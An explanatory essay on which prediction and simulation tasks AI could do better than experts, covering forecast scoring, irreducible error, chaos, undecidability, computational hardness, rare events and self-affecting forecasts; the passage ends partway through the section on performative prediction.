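# Which prediction and simulation tasks AI could do better than human experts, given the limits of predictability

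## What does it mean to predict better than an expert?

A prediction is a statement about an outcome one does not yet know, such as whether it will rain on Saturday, whether a tumour will come back, or whether a government will fall before spring. A simulation runs a model of a system forward to see how the system might behave. Trained people have long done both using instruments, equations and experience, and artificial intelligence (AI) now does much of this work too. AI already outperforms specialists in some fields. In others, both do about equally badly, and it is unclear whether AI needs to improve or whether nobody could do better.

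How much AI can improve on expert predictions depends on the limits of predictability. Small errors in measuring a system can grow until the forecast is useless, the data needed to answer a question may not exist, and people who hear a forecast may act on it and change the outcome. If the best experts already predict about as well as these limits allow, a more capable AI can do little better. It may improve much more on experts who lacked the time to read everything or reasoned badly about what they did read. Telling these situations apart takes a few tools, most of them from statistics and weather forecasting.

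### Outcomes, probabilities and courses of events

A forecaster can predict a single outcome ("it will rain") or give a probability ("a 70% chance of rain"). The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of specialists under the World Meteorological Organization, lists different methods for checking each. A single-outcome forecast leaves out how likely the outcome is. A farmer deciding whether to harvest early wants to know if the chance of rain is 55% or 95%, but the forecast is "it will rain" in both cases.

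One run of a simulation gives one possible course of events, often in great detail, which is easy to mistake for foresight. To get a probability, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting points (an ensemble) and count how often an outcome occurs. If it rains in 35 of 50 runs, the forecast is a 70% chance of rain, though faults in the model can make that figure inaccurate. Some simulations serve purposes other than forecasting. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) recommends treating a social model's output as what to expect, such as cooperation or conflict, under a given set of rules. So a claim that AI "simulates better than experts" could mean that it runs faster, that its output looks more lifelike, or that its probabilities are more accurate. A thousandfold speed-up is valuable, but it improves a forecast only if forecasters make use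 of it, for example by running a larger ensemble.

### Scoring a probability

Probabilities are hard to catch out. If a forecaster gives 70% and the event fails to happen, that alone refutes nothing. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that meteorologists had argued for over half a century about how to grade forecasts. The usual answer is now the Brier score. Take the forecast probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square the difference, and average over many forecasts. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (Some authors add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.)

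Squaring has a purpose. Suppose an event has a true chance $q$ and the forecaster says $p$. With chance $q$ the event happens and costs $(1-p)^2$; otherwise it costs $p^2$. The average is $p^2 - 2pq + q$, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows how adding and subtracting $q^2$ turns this into something more useful:

$$\text{expected Brier score} = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. It is zero when $p = q$, so a forecaster does best by giving an honest estimate. The term $q(1-q)$ does not depend on the forecast.

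Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given the available information. The best possible forecast is 70%, with an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An expert who says 60% has an expected score of 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. A machine with the same information can therefore beat this expert by at most 0.01 on average, and that difference would be hard to detect. In the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen, the expert scores better than the ideal forecaster (0.36 against 0.49). It would take roughly 340 independent questions of this kind for the expected difference to be two standard errors above zero.

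A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, and so on. This is a good property but a cheap one. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, anyone can say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping a single person decide about an umbrella. *Calibration in Context* (2026) accordingly splits the expected score into parts:

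$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Discrimination is the credit for giving different probabilities to cases that really do differ. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall average. This makes the average a natural baseline, the simple method a forecast must beat to show any skill. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful only if its score is lower than the uncertainty.

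In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on news questions with known answers, 27% of which had come out "yes", and tested it on 965 others. Answering 27% to every test question would have given a Brier score of about 0.204. The untrained model scored 0.186, and training with the Brier score as the reward improved this to 0.165. Much of that gain seems to come from better calibration. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.110 to 0.057, while a measure of how well the model ranked likely events above unlikely ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose only from 0.725 to 0.751.

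### The floor, and how it moves

The 0.21 in the worked example is the irreducible error, the error that even the best possible predictor would make with a given set of information. A score means very little without a rough idea of this error. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* that 55% accuracy is a striking success when predicting the direction of a stock price from past returns, but a miserable failure when predicting the movement of the Earth from the positions and masses of the sun and planets.

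The lowest error a forecaster can expect depends on the information available. Suppose a report the expert has not read would let a reader divide these events into two equal halves, one with a 95% chance and the other with 45%. The average is still 70%, but the reader's expected squared error is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on one half and 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 on the other, which averages 0.1475.

| Forecast | Information used | Expected Brier score |
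|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | None | 0.25 |
| Expert's 60% | Usual | 0.22 |
| Best possible, 70% | Usual | 0.21 |
| Best possible, 95% or 45% | Usual plus the report | 0.1475 |

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. If this expert is the best there is, the headroom has grown more than sevenfold, from 0.01 to 0.0725, although neither the expert nor the world has changed. Fudenberg and colleagues express the same idea as a ratio called "completeness", which is the improvement achieved over a naive rule divided by the improvement achievable. If the naive rule is to always say 50%, the expert's completeness is 75% on the usual information and 29% once the report counts as available information.

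Fudenberg and colleagues found the achievable score in real data by grouping cases with identical features and taking the best single prediction for each group. By this measure, a leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, while the best model they tried of how people imitate random sequences was 24% complete. The method needs many cases for every combination of features. When each case has thousands of features, no two cases match, so the achievable score has to be inferred.

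Yan and Rahal (2024) go further in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, arguing that nobody can know where the ceiling on accuracy lies, because nobody can show that all avoidable error has been removed. That seems strictly true, but we can still have evidence about where the ceiling is. Theory sometimes supplies a bound, as with chaotic systems, in which small errors grow quickly. When very different methods stall at the same score on the same data, that is also fair evidence, though not proof, that they are close to the ceiling for those data.

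Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues explain in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) that changing the features or the outcome changes the irreducible error, while adding training cases or learning from them better reduces only the rest, which they call learning error. For example, Yan and Rahal observe that predicting whether somebody will have a child is a different task from predicting when, with a different amount of randomness. Much of the technical literature calls the irreducible part "aleatoric" and the avoidable part "epistemic", but *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) cautions that neither is absolute, since a change of context can turn one into the other.

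### Where avoidable error comes from

A forecaster can be less accurate than is possible because they lack data or computation, use a wrong model, or judge poorly. More intelligence helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

Missing data are the hardest problem to overcome by reasoning. In the example, the unread report was worth 0.0625, over six times the gain from correcting the expert's 60% to 70%. If the report exists, a fast and tireless reader can get that gain. If nobody ever took the measurement, intelligence can suggest what to measure or design a better instrument, but someone still has to take the measurement, at a pace limited by the physical world. Some relevant events happen between the forecast and the outcome. Lundberg and colleagues count these as unmeasurable, and no one can read about them in advance.

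More of the same data doesn't always help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a case in which no amount of data from the training source would reveal the deciding fact, but a single observation from elsewhere would. A hospital that has only given a drug to adults could double its records every year and still not learn how the drug acts in infants.

A forecast can also be wrong because the forecaster's model is wrong. The model might assume a straight-line relationship where the true one is curved, or leave out an interaction between two causes. Machine learning exists largely to fix such errors, and a more intelligent system should fix more of them, provided the data can distinguish the right model from the wrong ones. According to *JUCAL* (2026), measuring more features per case reduces the irreducible uncertainty on average, but it can increase the model's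 own uncertainty, which then takes more cases to reduce.

Sometimes a model is accurate but takes too much computation to run. Physicists know the equations for turbulent air and for the electrons in a molecule, but they can't solve them in full detail for anything large. Bigger computers help, and so do better approximations, which a more intelligent predictor can find. In a chaotic system, though, extra computing improves predictions little once most of the error comes from imprecise measurements of the starting state.

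That leaves judgement, whose failings *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) explains with coins. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters must give the chance of two heads. A good forecaster who knows the result of the first toss says 0% or 50%. A biased forecaster also knows the result but wrongly believes the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, so they say 0% or 60%, which is too high on average. A noisy forecaster mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one and also says 0% or 50%. Those answers are right on average, but they vary independently of the outcome.

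When the same researchers applied the idea to a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, they attributed about half of the ordinary participants' error to noise, a quarter to bias and a quarter to lack of information. These shares don't measure how much forecasters could improve in practice, because they are based on a comparison with a forecaster who has full information, including signals that nobody could have had at the time. They are also averages over the different orders in which the faults could be removed. Still, the result is encouraging for AI forecasting, because correcting noise and bias requires no new data. Averaging several answers from the same model removes some of the noise, and developers can look for bias across thousands of past questions.

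### Better than whom?

A claim that AI predicts "better than experts" is incomplete unless it specifies which experts and what they had to work with. A simple statistical model may be enough to beat an expert working alone and unaided. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued decades ago that such models usually predict more accurately than people who have the same information. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance that found a small but consistent advantage for statistical models (0.12 standard deviations).

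Most professionals, however, work with software, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, show how much the choice of comparison can matter. They pooled 106 experiments that tested people, an AI system, and the two together. The combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 worse than whichever was better, the people or the AI. In one set of experiments they describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the pair with 69%; with bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so the systems are old. Many also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same studies, found tentative evidence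 that the combination did better where participants got feedback on outcomes.

Whether a machine beats human forecasters also depends on how those people were selected and whether they worked in teams. Thirty days before the questions closed, untrained individuals in the tournament that Satopää and colleagues analysed had a Brier score of 0.19, members of trained teams 0.14, and superforecasters (the top 2% of each year's participants, whom the organisers then had work together) 0.08. A developer whose machine scored 0.12 on those questions could truthfully claim that it beats trained human teams, even though it would be well behind the superforecasters.

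In the physical sciences, AI should usually be compared with the best conventional model, since nobody forecasts a fluid by hand. Researchers often choose a weaker one. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 articles that reported machine learning outperforming a standard numerical method on equations for fluids, and found that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline.

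The AI and the humans it is compared with must work under the same conditions, whoever those humans are. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, does this well. At least two specialists attempted each task with the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the AI. The organisers paid them to study the field beforehand and used the best human attempt as the standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults with a secondary education. That is a sensible baseline for general ability, but passing it doesn't show how an AI compares with experts.

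Timing can make a comparison as misleading as the choice of people can. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, distinguish forecasts made before a process begins from those made after "peeking" at its early stages. A film's opening weekend is a strong clue to its total takings. A program that has seen those figures will easily predict the total better than a studio executive who had to decide before filming whether to make the film, but the program and the executive have not really attempted the same task.

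## How does chaos limit prediction?

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially, until they change its whole later course. This requires no randomness. A standard example is a set of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963:

$$\dot{x} = 10(y-x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy-\tfrac{8}{3}z$$

The dots stand for rates of change. Anyone who knew x, y and z exactly at one moment could in principle work out their values at every later moment. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, ran the equations once from x = 20.0 and once from x = 20.1, with y and z unchanged. The two curves stay together for a while, then follow quite different paths. A forecaster who measured 20.1 when the true value was 20.0 would do well at first but would soon do no better than someone guessing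 from the long-run average.

### How fast errors grow

When two simulation runs start from almost the same state, the gap between them grows on average by a constant factor per unit of time, as long as the gap stays small. A gap that starts at δ is about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after time t. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive value is the usual sign of chaos. Researchers estimate λ by plotting the logarithm of the gap against time and measuring the slope. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. For the Lorenz equations, λ is about 0.9 and the Lyapunov time is about 1.1 units of time.

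Suppose a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerable size Δ. Setting $\delta e^{\lambda t} = \Delta$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

Because the forecast horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds only 2.3 Lyapunov times. The Lorenz system, for example, typically strays about 15 units from its average state, so let Δ be half of that, 7.4. An initial error of 0.1 then allows a forecast of ln 74, or 4.3 Lyapunov times. Cutting the error to 0.01 extends this to 6.6, and cutting it to 0.001 extends it to 8.9. Doubling the original horizon requires measuring 74 times more precisely, and doubling it again requires measuring about 5,500 times more precisely than that.

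The exponent is only an average. Errors grow faster in some states than in others, so some forecasts stay good for longer than the formula suggests. The formula also assumes a perfect model. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) derives a version for an imperfect one:

$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta + c\,\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is the error that the model adds at each step and c is a constant. A better model helps a lot while cε is much larger than δ. Once cε is well below δ, even a perfect model would barely extend the forecast, and extending it further requires a better measurement of the starting state.

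### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) used a simplified game of pinball to argue that chaos limits even an arbitrarily intelligent predictor. A ball rolls without friction on a flat table between three round disks set in a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. The player wants the ball to bounce between the disks for as long as possible.

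Suppose the ball is heading for a point slightly off a disk's centre, so that its line of travel misses the centre by a distance b. It hits the surface at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ, and leaves at an angle of 2θ to the line along which it came. Now imagine a second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side. It hits at a slightly different angle, θ + dθ, where db = R cos θ dθ. After the bounce the two paths are no longer parallel. They spread apart at an angle of 2dθ, and by the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk they are at least 2L dθ apart. Putting these together,

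$$\text{new error} \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db = 5\,db$$

because cos θ is never more than 1. The error grows at least fivefold with each bounce, and by at least $5^N$ after N bounces.

Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the diameter of an atom. Each bounce multiplies the error by 5, so after twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so if the predicted path led to the centre of a disk, the actual path would miss it. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces (ln 1000 / ln 5).

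Quantum mechanics rules out an error of zero. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely a ball's position is defined, the less precisely its momentum can be, and an error in momentum soon becomes an error in position. Heninger puts the smallest possible error at the diameter of an atom, which seems much too high for an object as heavy as a pinball. For a billiard ball that rolls one metre at one metre per second, *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (Albrecht and Phillips, 2012) calculates that the two uncertainties combine to at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, about two million times smaller than an atom. An atom's width is still a reasonable practical limit, since no real ball or disk is smoother than that.

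| Initial error in the ball's position | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.4 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.3 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ m (an atom) | 12 |
| 10⁻¹³ m | 16.3 |
| 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m (quantum limit for a billiard ball) | 21 |

So the limit in principle is closer to 21 bounces than 12, but this correction barely weakens Heninger's argument, because making the initial error two million times smaller adds only nine bounces. The table also overstates how many bounces are predictable, because it assumes the error grows as slowly as possible and ignores any initial error in the ball's velocity.

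In an ordinary game of billiards, the balls travel further between collisions, and the error grows about seventyfold each time. Albrecht and Phillips found that quantum uncertainty would determine which ball gets hit after about eight collisions. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) makes a similar calculation starting from the Planck length, 10⁻³⁵ m, far smaller than anything physicists can measure, and reaches complete uncertainty after about 16 collisions. For molecules in air, quantum uncertainty is large enough to determine which molecule gets hit even before the first collision.

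A full quantum calculation would not show where the ball goes either. Heninger explains in an appendix that the wave describing the ball spreads at the same rate as the ordinary error. After about a dozen bounces, the ball has some chance of being almost anywhere on the table. Even a perfect predictor could only state those chances, so the irreducible error here comes from physics itself.

### Predicting the ball and playing the game

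Heninger concluded that a player who can't predict the ball can't plan a strategy that works consistently, which puts a ceiling on skill. Critics objected that the calculation shows a limit on predicting the ball, which does not by itself limit skill at the game. They are right about real pinball, and Heninger's own account of professional players supports them. Professionals keep the ball away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic. They catch it on the flippers, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat.

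A player who could locate the ball to within 0.1 mm after each bounce and nudge it back on course would need to predict only one bounce ahead instead of twelve. Over that one bounce, the error would typically grow to about half a millimetre. Engineers control the unstable plasma in experimental fusion reactors in much the same way, using rapid corrections instead of long forecasts.

The calculation does limit skill if the launch is the player's only move, as in Heninger's idealised game. How much a limit on prediction matters therefore depends on how often one can observe the system and intervene. This is relevant to how powerful advanced AI could become.

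### What chaos leaves predictable

Forecasts of a chaotic system can be good for a few Lyapunov times, which in some systems is a very long time. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of around five million years. By the horizon formula, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position would take about 115 million years to grow as large as the distance from the Earth to the sun. Astronomers can therefore predict eclipses centuries ahead without worrying about chaos. But in the atmosphere, errors grow within days, so forecasts of each day's weather stop being useful after about two weeks.

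Long-run statistics also remain predictable. Two long Lorenz runs with different values of x at almost every moment will still have x above 10 about equally often. As Magri and colleagues explain, each run eventually visits every part of the same set of states, called the system's attractor, so a single long run is enough to work out the averages. This holds for ergodic systems, in which the starting point doesn't affect the long-run statistics.

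People often need to know a system's statistics more than its exact state at a given time. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a patient with long Covid, whose doctor cares more about the trend over months than about how the patient will feel next Tuesday. But the statistics hold only while the system keeps behaving in the same way. If a slow change in conditions pushes it into a new pattern, as rising greenhouse gases could do to parts of the climate, the old averages no longer apply. Durstewitz and colleagues say that such shifts are still hard to forecast.

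### Machine-learned forecasts of chaotic systems

Researchers usually measure forecasts of chaotic systems in Lyapunov times. The Lyapunov time is only a unit, and the formula allows a horizon of any length if the initial error is small enough, so a forecast can last well over one Lyapunov time without breaking a limit. *Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) describes recent methods as predicting "well-beyond the classical predictability timescale". A fairer test than counting Lyapunov times is to compare the learned model with a forecaster who has the true equations and the same starting data.

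*Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (Schötz and Boers, 2025) compares published methods for learning the Lorenz system from data with a much older technique, polynomial fitting. The published methods' forecasts had lengthened from one or two Lyapunov times in 1992 to about 13. Schötz and Boers fitted polynomials with hundreds of terms to the step from each state to the next, and did the arithmetic with more than 150 digits so that rounding would not spoil the fit. They counted a forecast as valid until its error reached half the system's typical variation.

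With data stored to about 15 digits, their model was valid for about 36 Lyapunov times, as was a very precise solver that used the true equations and started from the same rounded values. With about seven digits, the learned model and a solver each reached 15.7. The horizon formula predicts roughly 35 and 15 for these two cases. The improvement from 13 to 36 therefore came from a better model, which reached the limit but did not exceed it. Storing the data to more than 150 digits raised the limit, and the horizon rose to 105. The researchers think more complex polynomials would have extended it further.

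Knowing the equations doesn't guarantee the best forecast. A conventional solver that used the true equations but advanced in larger steps stayed close to the most precise solution for only 21.6 Lyapunov times, because its small errors added up. The learned model, trained on that precise solution, stayed close for 35.6. The learned model could do better because the solver was still well short of the limit.

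Schötz and Boers conclude that learning simple chaotic systems from noise-free data is effectively a solved problem. Real data are seldom noise-free, and very few instruments measure anything to 15 digits. With a 1% error in the starting state, the formula gives a prediction horizon of only about four Lyapunov times. When Schötz and Boers added noise to their data, the model's and the solver's horizons shrank to the same length. A forecaster can still extend the horizon somewhat by combining many noisy measurements to estimate the present state more precisely than any single measurement does. Schötz and Boers didn't attempt this, but they recommend it for future work.

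Noise can also act on the system itself, as when gusts of wind push a swinging pendulum, and this adds new errors throughout the forecast. Durstewitz and colleagues ran the Lorenz equations with such noise three times from the same starting point. The runs soon separated at a noise level of 1%, and at 10% the researchers call prediction beyond one Lyapunov time hopeless. They advise "great care" with any claim to do better on noisy chaotic systems.

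Forecasting an unfamiliar system from a short record of its behaviour is harder. Lai and colleagues built Panda to do this. They took 129 known chaotic systems, altered and combined them to make about 20,000 new ones, and trained a fairly small neural network on those. On 9,300 systems outside its training data, Panda was more accurate than several general forecasting models, some of them much larger. The approach seems to carry over to real data. *ChaosNexus* (2025) reports that another model, trained on synthetic chaotic systems, predicted weather records more accurately without training on them than rival models did after training on up to 473,000 samples.

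Still, these models' forecasts don't stay accurate for long. In a food-chain simulation, *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) found that Panda was accurate for several cycles but not over the long term, and that the general-purpose model Chronos-2 forecast poorly even at short range. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) compared methods on 135 textbook systems. By its fairly strict standard, the best of them stayed accurate for just over one Lyapunov time on average.

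Some of the models may not be learning the systems' rules. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, wrote a simple program that finds the earlier stretch of a record most like the latest one and copies what came next. On the same 135 systems, it beat leading pretrained models, including Chronos, which needed about a million times as much computation. Chronos did better, however, when the record was short. Copying improves slowly as the record gets longer. For a system with a two-dimensional attractor, a record a hundred times longer contains a match only ten times closer, which extends the forecast by about 2.3 Lyapunov times.

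Results on long-run statistics are mixed. Durstewitz and colleagues tested five pretrained models and found that only DynaMix, a small model trained to reproduce a system's overall behaviour, got the long-run pattern right. The others settled into a flat line or a repeating cycle. But Zhang and Gilpin's copying program reproduced the mix of fast and slow fluctuations in several systems better than DynaMix did. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes an even simpler model that closely matched all the Lyapunov exponents of a ten-variable system without being fitted to it.

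The models are probably still far from the limit on unfamiliar systems. The textbook tests use simulated data without noise, and even a short record of such data can contain a lot of information. In one of Schötz and Boers's examples, a record lasting 14.5 Lyapunov times was enough to predict the next 32. Their method won't scale to large systems, though, because its most complex polynomials have 969 terms with three variables and would have more than 10¹⁹ with a hundred. A learning method that could extract as much information from a record of a large system would improve forecasts considerably, until measurement errors became the main limit.

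## What else limits prediction besides chaos?

Chaos makes forecasts fail when measurements are slightly wrong, but even perfect measurements would not make everything predictable. Some questions take too much computation to answer, and some have no general method of solution. Some events are so rare that past cases tell us little about how likely they are. A forecast can also change the outcome it describes, and some outcomes depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. A more capable AI could reduce some of these limits a lot and others hardly at all.

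### Questions that no computation can answer

*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) describes a moving particle whose long-term future nobody can work out in general, even from an exactly known starting point. Ordinary chaos is simpler, and can be pictured as a long string of digits that moves one place to the left at each step. Predicting the leading digit 100 steps ahead requires about 100 digits of the starting state, so small errors ruin the forecast, but anyone who has those digits can look up the right one.

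Moore changed the rule so that, at each step, the system replaces a few digits near the middle of the string and then shifts the string left or right, depending on what those digits were. This lets the system imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape, so it can carry out any computation that a real computer can. Predicting where the system will end up is therefore as hard as determining whether a given computer program will ever stop.

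Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applied it to its own code and then did the opposite of what the method predicted, so the method would be wrong about that program.

Moore showed that a particle bouncing between suitably curved mirrors can follow the new rule. No general method can then decide whether the particle will ever reach a given region or calculate its long-run averages, though such averages remain predictable in ordinary chaos. Moore calls these systems "somewhat contrived" but thinks three bodies moving under gravity could plausibly be as complex. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that physicists have since connected undecidable problems to a growing number of physical systems.

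Forecasters will rarely run into this limit. It concerns what happens over unlimited time, and anyone who knows the starting state can find out where the particle will be after a thousand bounces by simulating them. Moore's particle also needs unlimited precision, because the digits of its position serve as the computer's tape. No real table is smooth below the width of an atom, so a table 10 cm wide has room for only about 30 binary digits in each direction. A computer with such a short tape must eventually stop or repeat itself, and a forecaster could in principle work out which.

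### Systems without shortcuts

Astronomers can use a formula to calculate where a planet in a simple orbit will be in any future year, without working through the years in between. For some other systems, the only way to learn the state after a million steps is to work through all million steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

Computational irreducibility does not always prevent prediction, because a simulation may need as many steps as the real system but can take them faster. If a program simulates a day of events in a minute, a forecaster has nearly a day's warning. Irreducibility matters most when the simulation is slower than reality, as a full quantum simulation of a large molecule would be.

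Forecasters can also leave out detail, as when they predict that a cup of coffee will cool without following every molecule. Describing a system only by its larger or slower features is called coarse-graining. A more intelligent predictor could find useful descriptions of this kind that people have missed, but no method for finding them would always work. In *On the predictability of coupled automata*, Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1991) studied groups of identical simple machines under a shared control rule. They proved that such groups are easy to predict if the rule has a certain symmetry and hard to predict otherwise, and that no general procedure can test a rule for that symmetry.

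### Hard problems, and a barrier that fell

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the solving time grows with the number of items, n. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, the class P contains problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The class NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. With 100 items, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

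Most researchers believe some NP problems are not in P, but the question was still open in December 2026. The question matters for prediction because finding a short formula that fits past data is an NP problem.

Still, calling a problem "hard" means that every fast method fails on some inputs, and a forecaster may never meet these worst cases. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow writes that, apart from breaking codes, examples of practical problems that we could solve only if P equaled NP are running out.

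Approximate answers can also be much easier to get than exact ones. In 3-SAT, a standard NP problem, the task is to find out whether any setting of a group of true-or-false variables satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a specified value. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ settings, too many to try. But a program that checks 10,000 random settings can usually estimate the share that work to within one percentage point. Ensemble forecasts rely on the same principle. Sampling fails when the share is tiny, because if none of the 10,000 settings works, the true share could be zero or one in a million.

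Some computational barriers are only conjectures. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that any method for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest puzzles with n variables, for some fixed c greater than zero. Theorists used it to derive many other hardness results. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted it. Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new method's running time, which is, apart from a minor factor,

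$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent still grows with n, but eventually more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of that refutation on October 16 with no human input.

People had believed such conjectures partly because attempts to disprove them kept failing. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), also on Computational Complexity, gives this as a reason for believing several of them, but notes that it is not mathematical evidence. A more intelligent system might remove other limits that rest on the same kind of evidence, but it can't remove Turing's, because that limit is a theorem.

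The refutation did not make any practical calculation faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method just tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number far larger than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for some other well-known NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

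### Rare events and changed conditions

Suppose a river has had two severe floods in 50 years of records. The simplest estimate is a 4% chance of a severe flood each year, but the record fits a true chance of 1% or 10% about equally well. The probability of exactly two floods in 50 years would be 7.6% in the first case and 7.8% in the second. A standard 95% confidence interval for the yearly chance runs from 0.5% to 13.7%, and no amount of intelligence can produce a more precise estimate from the count alone.

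More data would improve the estimate only slowly. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of floods, so estimating the chance of a flood to within a tenth of its value takes about 100 floods. At a 4% chance per year, that means about 2,500 years of records, and the river and the climate would change in that time.

Testing forecasters on rare events is slow too. If each event has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 0.1% has an expected Brier score only 0.00008 worse than one who says 1%. That difference would take about 2,000 independent questions to reach two standard errors.

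One way round the problem is to break a rare event into more common parts. If each of a factory's two pumps fails in 1% of emergencies, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But if one emergency in 1,000 is a flood that disables both pumps, the chance is about 11 in 10,000. An AI might notice a shared weakness that the engineers had missed, or simulate thousands of possible emergencies. Its answer would still depend on assumptions that very few real cases have tested.

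Even a very large record may not help if conditions change. Statisticians call it distribution shift when the cases a model is used on differ from the cases it learned from. For example, a hospital that has given a drug only to adults would face this problem if it began giving it to infants. Record-breaking weather causes similar trouble for AI weather models.

A small trial could show how the drug acts in infants, and someone who understood well how their bodies break it down might predict much of the result. Intelligence therefore helps more with distribution shift than with a shortage of past cases, because an intelligent forecaster can work out causes and choose what to measure next.

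### Forecasts that change the outcome

Sometimes the forecast itself causes the shift, an effect known as reflexivity. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions "performative" and gives the example of a bank that charges a customer a higher interest rate because it thinks they may fail to repay a loan. The higher rate makes the customer more likely to default.

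A forecast can also make itself wrong by changing how people behave. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this makes accurate economic forecasts generally impossible (Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). But in 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a public forecast can influence people and still come true.

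Say the organisers of a festival forecast what share of a town will attend. People dislike crowds, so if the forecast is f, the share who come is 0.9 − 0.6f. A forecast of 50% brings 60% of the town, and a forecast of 60% brings 54%. To find a forecast that comes true, set attendance equal to the forecast:

$$f = 0.9 - 0.6f, \qquad f = \frac{0.9}{1.6} = 0.5625$$

If the organisers forecast 56.25%, then 56.25% will come.

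Some forecast like this must exist whenever attendance changes continuously with the forecast. Attendance can't be less than 0% or more than 100%, so it is at least as high as a forecast of 0% and no higher than a forecast of 100%. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

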